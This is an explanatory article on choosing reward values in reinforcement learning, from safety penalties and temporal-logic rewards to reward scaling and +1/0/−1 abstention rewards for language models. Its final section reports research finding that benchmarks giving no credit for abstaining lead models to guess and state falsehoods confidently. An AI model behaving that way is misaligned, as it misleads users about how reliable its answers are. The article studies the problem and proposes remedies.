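Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a general formula for the penalty. It multiplies the range of the ordinary rewards by the longest expected time any policy takes to finish, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. At p = 0.25 this gives 1 × 2/0.5 = 4. The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but not always the smallest one that works. They say that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, but a penalty of 3 would be enough in their own example. Since a designer rarely knows the quantities in the formula, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns, from the difference between the lowest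 and highest values it has seen so far.

### When no penalty works

If the agent can't be sure of avoiding the bad event, a larger penalty may not help. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* where the agent must reach a goal without touching a bad state. It chooses between two actions. Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ leads to a harmless state and then the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leads to a bad state that the agent never leaves. Since a₁ never succeeds and a₂ succeeds with probability 1 − p, the agent should choose a₂ whenever p is below 1.

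Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state earns −r, and γ = 0.8. The values of the two actions are

V(a₁) = γ² − r·γ
V(a₂) = (1 − p)·γ² − r·p·γ/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by γ shows that a₂ is better when

r·(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > p·γ

The table gives the penalty this requires, along with the discounted weight of the bad states under each action.

| p | Weight of bad states, a₁ | Weight of bad states, a₂ | Penalty that makes a₂ optimal |
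|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | above 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.76 | above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | none |

At p = 0.3, raising the penalty r makes matters worse because it increases the lead of action a₁ over a₂, from 0.192 with no penalty to 0.592 with a penalty of 1 and 4.192 with a penalty of 10. Littman and colleagues note in a footnote that a₂ would become optimal if r were below −0.48, but a negative penalty would reward the agent for bumping into things.

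The penalty fails because its total grows with each step the agent spends in bad states, whereas the designer wanted zero visits and considers any number above zero equally bad. A larger penalty therefore favors the action with the lower expected discounted number of steps in bad states. At p = 0.3, that action is a₁, with 0.8 steps against 1.2.

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3, but this is true only if all bad states earn the same reward. A designer who knew the environment could penalise only the state that a₁ passes through, though that penalty might not help in another environment. Lowering the discount factor γ also helps here, because some penalty works whenever p is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.6 and p = 0.3, any penalty above 0.72 makes a₂ optimal. However, the designer would have to know p to choose γ.

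### Adding one bit of memory

Littman and colleagues explain that if the agent's state records whether it has touched a bad state yet, the reward function can give a penalty only on the first encounter. This change alone makes a₂ optimal only if r is above p·γ/(1 − p), which is 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9. The required penalty still depends on p because an agent that takes a₁ still collects the reward for reaching the goal.

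Their full construction also removes that reward. The agent earns 1 if it reaches the goal with a clean record and 0 otherwise. Action a₁ is then worth 0 and a₂ is worth (1 − p)·γ², so a₂ is better for every p below 1, with no penalty to tune. Later in the paper, Littman and colleagues write that their method selects a₁ for every p. This must be a slip, since a₁ always fails the task and a₂ is better by their own analysis.

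They generate such rewards automatically from formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The task above is written "not bad until goal". A program turns the formula into a small machine that tracks the agent's progress, then combines the machine's states with those of the environment. In one grid world, the agent has to reach a red cell without touching blue, then reach a green cell. The agent walks around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red. Tracking progress increases the number of states from 25 to 98.

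Ordinary LTL can make the best action hard to learn. Suppose the goal is to stay in a good state forever, and the agent can choose between an action that never leaves the state and one that leaves with probability 0.0001 at each step. The first succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but telling them apart takes a very large number of trials, and no fixed number is enough for every possible leaving probability. Littman and colleagues therefore use geometric LTL, a variant in which each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the second action succeeds about 99.9% of the time, so choosing it by mistake barely lowers the chance of success.

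Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that this change makes the objective learnable, meaning that some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the number of states and actions and on the accuracy and confidence required. They show that an objective is learnable whenever any two runs that start with the same steps for long enough receive almost the same score. "Always" without expiry fails this condition, because a run can go wrong after any number of good steps.

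However, the designer must still choose a number, the expiry rate. Littman and colleagues note that their agents tend to prefer finishing quickly, before an operator expires. Depending on the rate, an agent may therefore choose a fast, risky route over a slow, safe one.

### Why memory is not always enough

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider one of the simplest goals, maximising the probability of ever reaching a target. They prove that, with discounting, no reward function gives the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on the agent's whole history.

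For example, suppose a fast action reaches the target on the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the target with probability 0.001 at each step. The slow action is certain to succeed eventually, so it is the right choice. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, however, the fast action is worth about 0.89 and the slow one about 0.09. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the slow action better, at about 0.91 against 0.90. But if the probability of reaching the target from the waiting state drops to 0.0001 per step, the slow action is worth only about 0.5, and the agent again chooses the fast one.

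The general proof starts with a world where the fast action always succeeds and the agent never escapes from the waiting state. Any correct reward function must give the fast action a higher return there, by some margin. The proof then gives the fast action a tiny probability of failing, and the agent a tiny probability per step of escaping from the waiting state. If both changes are small enough, the returns shift by less than the margin, so the fast action still has the higher return even though only the slow action now reaches the target with certainty.

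Alur and colleagues also show that long-run average rewards avoid the problem. The designer gives a reward of 0 at every step before the agent reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards. The average over an endless run is 1 if the agent ever arrives, however late, and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. To make the agent stay safe, the designer gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Both cases need only two reward levels, and their values don't need tuning.

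*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this to every goal that LTL can express. Its main example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Rewards that depend only on the current move can't express this goal, because a single visit doesn't change the long-run average reward. A reward function with memory can track whether the car has visited zero, one or several times, and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one. The paper proves that every LTL goal has a suitable reward function with finite memory that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, though the designer still needs a list of the states and actions. The agent can learn the optimal policy by solving a series of discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1, but there is no guarantee of how long this takes.

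In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) try to make these translations practical for continuing tasks, in which nobody resets the agent to a starting position. They restrict the goals to ones that no finite sequence of mistakes can rule out, such as returning to a charging dock again and again. Their basic guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their method also allows a second objective, which the agent maximises only among policies that satisfy the first, so nobody has to choose a penalty that balances the two.

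Discounted translations still need settings that suit the environment. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) reviews several translations that guarantee an optimal policy only with suitable settings, and finds it unclear how to choose these settings even with some knowledge of the environment. Shao analyzes how to choose the settings for his own method, but the choice still depends on the environment.

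Reward values are easier to choose for goals with a deadline. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs and gives the reward only at the end, based on whether the run satisfied the formula. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success, as it is when a program grades a language model's answer.

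In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that uses no rewards and instead estimates the transition probabilities directly. It works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best achievable probability of reaching the target. Eventually the assumption is true and the tolerance is smaller than the difference between the best policies and the next best. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. Which stage that is depends on properties of the environment that the user doesn't know.

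### Rewards that rule out dominated policies

A designer who accepts a weaker guarantee can still use ordinary discounted rewards and choose their values without knowing the transition probabilities. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) divide the states into goals, obstacles and background states. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict difference at some step. Zhou and colleagues require only that the rewards lead to a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates.

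This is a weaker requirement than maximising the probability of success. In the example with the waiting state, the fast action is more likely to have reached the target early on, but the slow action is more likely to reach it eventually. Neither action dominates the other, so a reward function may favour either.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal in every such environment if

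r_obs < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term, F, is the return from moving through background states forever. The condition compares the goal and obstacle rewards with F because the agent receives each of those rewards only once, on arrival, but receives the background reward at every step. If the agent kept receiving the goal or obstacle reward forever, the order r_obs < r_background < r_goal would be enough.

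To prove the theorem, consider a run that reaches a goal at step t. It earns r_background for t steps and then r_goal, so its return is

F·(1 − γᵗ) + γᵗ·r_goal = F + γᵗ·(r_goal − F)

A run that hits an obstacle at step t has a return of F − γᵗ·(F − r_obs), and a run that never ends has a return of F. The published proof leaves out runs that never end, but including them doesn't change the result. Reaching a goal therefore adds a bonus to F, and hitting an obstacle subtracts a penalty from it. The theorem's condition makes both the bonus and the penalty positive.

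Since γᵗ equals (1 − γ)(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …), we can replace a single bonus on arrival with a smaller one at every later step. Let Gₜ be the probability that the policy has reached a goal by step t, and Oₜ the probability that it has hit an obstacle by then. Averaging over runs gives

V = F + (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ·[(r_goal − F)·Gₜ − (F − r_obs)·Oₜ]

where the sum is over all steps t. If one policy dominates another, its Gₜ is never lower and its Oₜ is never higher. Every term in its sum is at least as large and at least one is larger, so it has a higher value. A dominated policy therefore can't be optimal.

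Zhou and colleagues illustrate the condition on a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell. They use γ = 0.9, so F is ten times the background reward.

| Lava | Background | Goal | F | Condition | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | Fails, since lava equals F | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Holds | Pareto-optimal |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | Fails, since lava is above F | Dominated |

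The first reward function lies exactly on the boundary and still gives a Pareto-optimal policy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the last row, the penalty for background steps is so large that the optimal policy is to end the task quickly by any means. Stepping into lava on the next move gives a return of −1.8, while reaching a goal in three moves gives −2.44.

All three rows put lava below background and background below the goal, as most designers would. To test how often this order is enough, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions that satisfied it. In this grid, 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. The exact share depends on the grid and on how the rewards are drawn, but a simple calculation suggests that the high share isn't a coincidence. If we draw three numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and sort them, only about 8% of the draws satisfy the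 condition at γ = 0.9, because the background reward has to be close to zero compared with the others.

The theorem doesn't cover the example from Littman and colleagues, where the agent passes through a bad state on its way to the goal. If touching any bad state ended the task, a₁ would always fail and a₂ would dominate it for every p below 1. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for obstacles, background states and goals would then be enough. Ending the task at the first bad state has the same effect as the extra bit of memory.

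### More than three tiers

Some tasks have intermediate stages, such as picking up a key before opening a door. For k tiers, numbered from worst to best, Zhou and colleagues require every reward to be zero or negative and each one to satisfy

rᵢ < rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ)

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the top tier's reward to 0 and each lower reward rᵢ to rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ) − δ, where δ is a small positive number. One immediate step in a tier is then worse than staying in the tier above it forever. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the rewards from the top down are 0, −δ, −11δ, −111δ and so on. Their magnitudes grow faster at higher discount factors. The rewards in Zhou and colleagues' illustrative six-tier grid start with 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1 and −842.1, which fits δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Tiers also sped up learning in the experiments.

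The guarantee for more than three tiers is weaker than this steep spacing suggests. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other policy can do at least as well as the optimal one on every tier at once, meaning that it visits the worst tier no more often and every other tier at least as often. But their proof uses only the fact that the worst tier has the lowest reward, so it works for any rewards above that in the other tiers. They also argue that an agent in a middle tier treats the higher tiers as goals and the lower ones as obstacles. This argument is informal because the three-tier theorem assumes that reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task, whereas an agent that reaches a middle tier can fall back.

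### What the designer still has to decide

The designer has to know which states belong to which tier. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this takes knowledge of the environment, although it doesn't require transition probabilities. For the warehouse robot, a collision is easy to label as an obstacle and a delivery as a goal, but a position from which a collision is already unavoidable may be much harder to recognise.

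The theorem also doesn't determine which policy is better when neither dominates the other. Suppose that on the next step a bold policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and hits an obstacle otherwise, while a cautious one reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise wanders safely forever. With a goal reward of 1 and a background reward of 0, every positive obstacle penalty satisfies the theorem's condition, but the bold policy is better if the penalty is below 4 and the cautious one if it is above 4.

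The gaps between r_goal, F and r_obs therefore play the same role as the gaps between reward levels in a continuing task. The order of the three values rules out dominated policies, and the ratio of the gaps determines which of the remaining policies is best. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. If these are percentage points and both outcomes would happen at the same step, the agent accepts the trade when (r_goal − F)/(F − r_obs) is above 1.6.

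## How reward sizes and extra levels change learning

An agent can take much longer to learn with one reward function than with another, even if both have the same optimal policies. This is because the agent acts on estimates that it revises after each step, and the rewards influence which actions look good before those estimates are accurate.

### Goal rewards and step penalties

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The designer can give a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step, or −1 at every step until the episode ends. If the agent arrives at step d, the first return is γᵈ⁻¹ and the second is

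−(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) = γ/(1 − γ) × γᵈ⁻¹ − 1/(1 − γ)

The second return is a positive affine transformation of the first, so the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. But Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of change can make an intractable learning problem tractable. They studied Q-learning in deterministic environments and counted the steps the agent needs to reach the goal for the first time.

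Their agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and all Q-values start at zero. With the goal reward, every update before the agent first reaches the goal replaces a zero with 0 + γ × 0, which is still zero. The Q-values therefore don't record which actions the agent has tried, so at best it wanders at random. For example, a row of 20 rooms might have two levers in each, one that opens the way forward and one that sends the agent back to the first room. An agent that pulls levers at random needs about 2.1 million pulls on average to get through all 20 rooms, and each extra room doubles that number.

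With the penalty, each update sets the Q-value of the latest action to −1 plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The Q-value of a tried action therefore drops to −1 or below, while that of an untried action stays higher, at 0. Values keep falling as the agent revisits familiar states, which drives it towards actions it hasn't tried. According to *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022), the number of steps is then at most on the order of |A||S|², where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For the 20 rooms, |A||S|² is 800.

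In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give the bound as n³ for n states, since a state can have about as many different actions as there are states. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst case, up to a constant factor, because any such algorithm can need (n³ − n)/6 steps in one family of environments. In easier environments, it is still possible to improve on Q-learning with penalties. An agent that builds a map and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action never needs more steps than Q-learning with the same tie-breaking, and sometimes needs only on the order of n².

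The penalty works because it makes the initial Q-values optimistic, meaning at least as high as the best return the agent can get. Koenig (1997) proves in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that the goal reward also has a bound of order n³ if all Q-values start at 1 instead of 0.

In a continuing task, adding c to every reward has the same effect on exploration as lowering every initial Q-value by c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, for example, adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to lowering every initial Q-value by 100. This is because a learner with rewards r + c whose initial Q-values are all higher by c/(1 − γ) ranks the actions identically, at every step, to a learner with rewards r. Every update preserves the difference between their Q-values, by the same calculation as for the Bellman equation earlier. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number has no such effect if the initial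 Q-values are zero, because it multiplies all the Q-values by the same number.

These bounds apply only to deterministic environments. Koenig warns that when outcomes are random, a few unlucky results can push an action's Q-value below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may then never try that action again.

### Choosing rewards for a large action gap

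The action gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the second best. Sowerby and colleagues argue that a larger gap makes learning faster, because small errors in the estimated Q-values are less likely to change which action looks best. They compared three reward functions, with γ = 0.95, on a chain of 60 states that the agent must cross from the left end to the right end.

| Reward function | Goal state | Other states | Smallest action gap |
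|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Action penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Combination | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

The agent learned at a similar speed with the penalty and the combination, and more slowly with the goal reward. This doesn't show that the action gap was the cause, because the optimism of the initial values explains the result just as well. The gap is smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal, where a wrong move wastes one step. It is γ⁵⁹(1 − γ) with the goal reward, 20 times that with the penalty and 21 times that with the combination. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would therefore give the same gap as the penalty, but an agent whose values start at zero would still have nothing to guide it until it first reached the goal.

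Sowerby and colleagues provide more informative evidence from the textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell. They drew about 10 million random reward functions, each giving every state its own reward between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and the speed of Q-learning varied widely among them. Learning tended to be fastest when the target policy would have stayed optimal at much lower discount factors, because the agent could then find the right action without looking far ahead. They call the lowest such discount factor the subjective discount.

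They then used linear programming to choose the rewards, as Abel and colleagues did for lists of policy comparisons. In every state, the target action's value must exceed each alternative's by at least δ, at both the real discount factor and a lower one. The program maximizes δ while keeping all rewards between −1 and 1. Without these bounds, scaling up the rewards could increase δ indefinitely.

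For the grid, the program produced rewards of −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, compared with textbook values of −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times with the program's rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook ones, averaged over 100 runs. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than at the lowest possible one.

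Zhou and colleagues call the approach impractical because the designer needs the transition probabilities and the target policy to write this program. Two of the methods in Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) have a similar requirement. In both, an expert who already knows the optimal policy designs rewards that speed up learning, and in one the expert adjusts the rewards to the learner's current policy.

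### When intermediate rewards help

Rewards for partial progress add levels, and badly chosen ones can slow learning. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the 60-state chain, one every three states. When every subgoal earned −0.7 and the other states before the goal earned −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned much faster with subgoal rewards, computed by linear programming, that rose towards the goal. Giving every state its own reward also worked well with designed values, but it worked much worse with values that produced an action gap near zero.

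In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) study a chain of five states. The agent earns 1 each time it enters or stays in the last state, x each time it enters or stays in the middle state, and 0 otherwise. Going to the last state is optimal as long as x is below γ, but this takes longer to learn when x is larger. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent already knows the full value of staying in the middle. Its estimate for the last state has to include 21 rewards before leaving the middle looks better if x = 0.8, but only two if x = 0.1. Learning takes even longer if the agent rarely sees the last state, which the researchers simulated by skipping up to 90% of the updates for moves into it. Under those conditions, their alternative agent, which maximises the largest discounted reward instead of the sum, learned much faster than the standard one because its estimate for the last state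 is correct after a single update.

Zhou and colleagues tested the tiered rewards from the previous section, in which each tier of states earns far less than the tier above it. They first used a grid where the agent collects four flags in order before going to the goal, which gives six tiers. Q-learning was faster with tiered rewards than with a reward of −1 per step and 1 at the goal. It was slowest by far when they kept that step penalty and used the tiers as a potential for reward shaping.

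The shaping failed because it made the initial Q-values extremely pessimistic. At γ = 0.9, the lowest tier has a potential of −1,111.1, so shaping adds 0.1 × 1,111.1 to the reward for a step within that tier. The step then earns about +110 instead of −1, and an agent whose Q-values start at zero prefers actions it has already tried. When Zhou and colleagues set the initial Q-values very high for all three reward functions, shaping did better, but tiered rewards were still fastest.

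They also varied the number of tiers in a 90-state chain and three small grids, two of which had hazards. With more tiers, both Q-learning and R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, first reached the goal sooner. However, the tiers depended on each state's distance from the goal, and in the two hazardous grids also on its distance from the start, so adding tiers gave the agent more precise information about where to go. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this information from the effect of having more reward levels.

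The results were less uniform in three tasks where a neural network learned from images. In an empty room, more tiers made learning faster and steadier. In a task with a locked door and a key, 7 and 9 tiers worked about equally well, and both worked clearly better than 3 or 5. In a task with four connected rooms, learning was fastest with 5 tiers and slower with 7 and 9.

Zhou and colleagues believe that rescaling caused the slowdown. They rescaled all the tiers to fit between −1 and 0 because neural networks tend to learn more reliably from small rewards. Since the spacing between tiers grows steeply, this pushes the upper tiers closer together. The table shows the effect on five tiers.

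| Tier | Rescaled reward at γ = 0.99 | Rescaled reward at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.000001 | −0.067 |
| 3 | −0.0001 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.467 |
| 1 (worst) | −1 | −1 |

Zhou and colleagues lowered γ to 0.5 in these experiments because the top three tiers would be nearly indistinguishable to a network at γ = 0.99. With nine tiers at γ = 0.5, the top two still differ by about 0.004, which is small but far larger than the differences of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ that they cite. They did not test whether small differences between tiers caused the slowdown, so its cause remains unknown.

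### Clipping rewards

Reward size affects learning more in a neural network than in a table of Q-values. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If the returns double, the network's errors double, and so do the weights in its last layer. Updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the errors and those weights, so they quadruple. A learning rate that suits one game can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

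DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings, avoided this by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Pong, where rewards never exceed 1 in size, clipping changes nothing. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, many times more than a pellet, but after clipping both earn 1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if all non-zero rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it gets rewards, regardless of their size.

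Clipping can therefore merge reward levels and change the optimal policy. Suppose the warehouse robot with four speed settings earns 10 for a parcel delivered on time, 5 for a late one and 0 for a broken one. The middle ratio is 0.5, so the brisk setting is optimal. Clipping changes the rewards to 1, 1 and 0, which raises the middle ratio to 1. The slow setting, which delivers every parcel late, then becomes optimal.

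### Rescaling without merging levels

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for reward clipping. The algorithm tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on (value − μ)/σ. This positive affine transformation preserves the order of the actions and the ratios of the gaps between their values.

When μ and σ change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. For example, suppose the network outputs 14 for an action while μ = 0 and σ = 1. If μ rises to 10 and σ to 2, an output of 14 would represent a prediction of 2 × 14 + 10 = 38. PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes 2, which represents 2 × 2 + 10 = 14.

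PopArt without clipping did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games. The median difference in score, measured relative to human players, was only 0.4 percentage points in PopArt's favour, but the results for individual games changed a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large reward, but scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents look only about a dozen seconds ahead. Clipping changed the objective, but in this game that happened to produce better long-run scores.

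Rescaling made a larger difference when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent with PopArt had a median score of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with the original ones. Without PopArt, it scored about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with the original ones.

Later Atari agents mostly compressed large values instead. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards at the time, used in agents up to Agent57, then the strongest. A common formula, given in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is

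f(x) = sign(x)·(√(|x| + 1) − 1)

The formula turns 1,600 into 39 and 100 into about 9, so larger values stay larger. But it is curved, like the square root of the return earlier, so it can change which action looks best when outcomes are random. For example, a guaranteed return of 3 and an even gamble between 8 and 0 both have an average compressed value of 1, although the gamble returns 4 on average.

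Adam, a widely used method for updating a network's weights, removes part of the scale problem without any change to the rewards. It divides each update by a running estimate of its recent size, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has much less effect on the updates. *Return-based Scaling* found that Adam seems to cancel out many of the scale differences between Atari games. With a simpler method that doesn't rescale its updates, the agent did little better than chance at any learning rate.

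### Subtracting the average reward

A constant added to every reward can also hide the differences between actions. *Reward Centering* illustrates this with three states, A, B and C, that the agent visits in a cycle. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn 0, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is the constant 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A network has to learn this constant for every state before its estimates show the differences of 1 or 2 between states. Subtracting the average reward from every reward leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

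The agent can estimate the average reward by moving its estimate a little towards each new reward. This gives the average for the policy it is following, which may differ from the policy it is learning about. *Reward Centering* therefore also proposes updating the average with the same prediction error that updates the values. An error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of actions in a continuing task.

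In 2025, Wan and colleagues tested this method on 21 continuing tasks with simulated robots and Atari games, using five standard algorithms. All five did poorly when every reward included a large constant, but centering made them insensitive to it. Centering also improved performance on many of the tasks and didn't reduce it on the others. Performance still fell as the discount factor approached 1, but much less sharply than without centering. The Atari tasks still used rewards of −1, 0 and 1, following what Wan and colleagues describe as existing practice.

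Wan and colleagues also varied the penalty that a simulated robot receives when it falls and has to start again. As expected, a larger penalty led to fewer falls. In some cases it also raised the overall reward. They conclude that a designer can treat the penalty's size as a setting of the learning method as well as part of the task. In language-model training, group normalisation both centers and rescales rewards.

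## Correct, wrong and "I don't know": three rewards in language-model training

A language model that may decline questions can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". If developers reward these outcomes differently, there are three reward levels, and the middle ratio determines how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it.

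### When to answer

Suppose the model's answer would be correct with probability p. Answering is then a gamble between r_correct and r_wrong, while abstaining earns r_abstain for certain. As with the lotteries earlier, the gamble is better when p is above the middle ratio:

p > (r_abstain − r_wrong)/(r_correct − r_wrong)

If abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the ratio is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. The reward then has only two levels, and raising the reward for a correct answer can't make abstention worthwhile.

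A common choice is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. This gives the threshold λ/(1 + λ) from earlier, which researchers call Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

| λ | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected reward for answering at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
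| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

To get a threshold of t, the developer sets the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). The penalty grows quickly as t approaches 1, reaching 99 at a threshold of 99%.

### The case for penalising wrong answers

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that it persists partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests encourage guessing.

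Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under the rubric than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose that tests penalise errors and state the confidence threshold in the instructions. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. If the test doesn't state the penalty, no single model is best, because a bold model does better when the penalty is low and a cautious one does better when it is high. If the test states the penalty, one model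 can adapt to every threshold, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its answers and errors across thresholds.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the main benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which depends on the application. Their argument is about the best response to a grading rule, which training may not produce.

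### Training with +1, 0 and −1

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 as a training reward for two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models were trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm that has the model attempt each question several times and converts the rewards of these attempts into advantages by group normalisation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

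The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents. Only the reward for abstaining changed between training runs. Correct answers always earned +1 and wrong answers −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
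| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

When abstaining earned the same as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining, as the rule predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain more and give fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0 abstained on 84.5% of them, while the one trained with a reward of −1 answered nearly all of them wrongly.

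Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward of 0 because it gave the best balance. Their main measure, correct minus wrong, favours that choice because it also scores abstentions at 0. If an abstention counts as half a point instead, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. If it counts as minus half a point, the neutral model scores 25.2 and the one trained with −0.5 scores 23.1, so training on a reward doesn't always produce the best model by that reward.

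Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it seemed unable to answer. If a question had no correct answer in 256 attempts before training, abstaining on it earned +1 and anything else −1. This improved the score when abstentions on other questions counted as wrong answers, but slightly reduced it when they earned 0. Wei and colleagues think the labels marking questions as unanswerable for the model became outdated as it learned.

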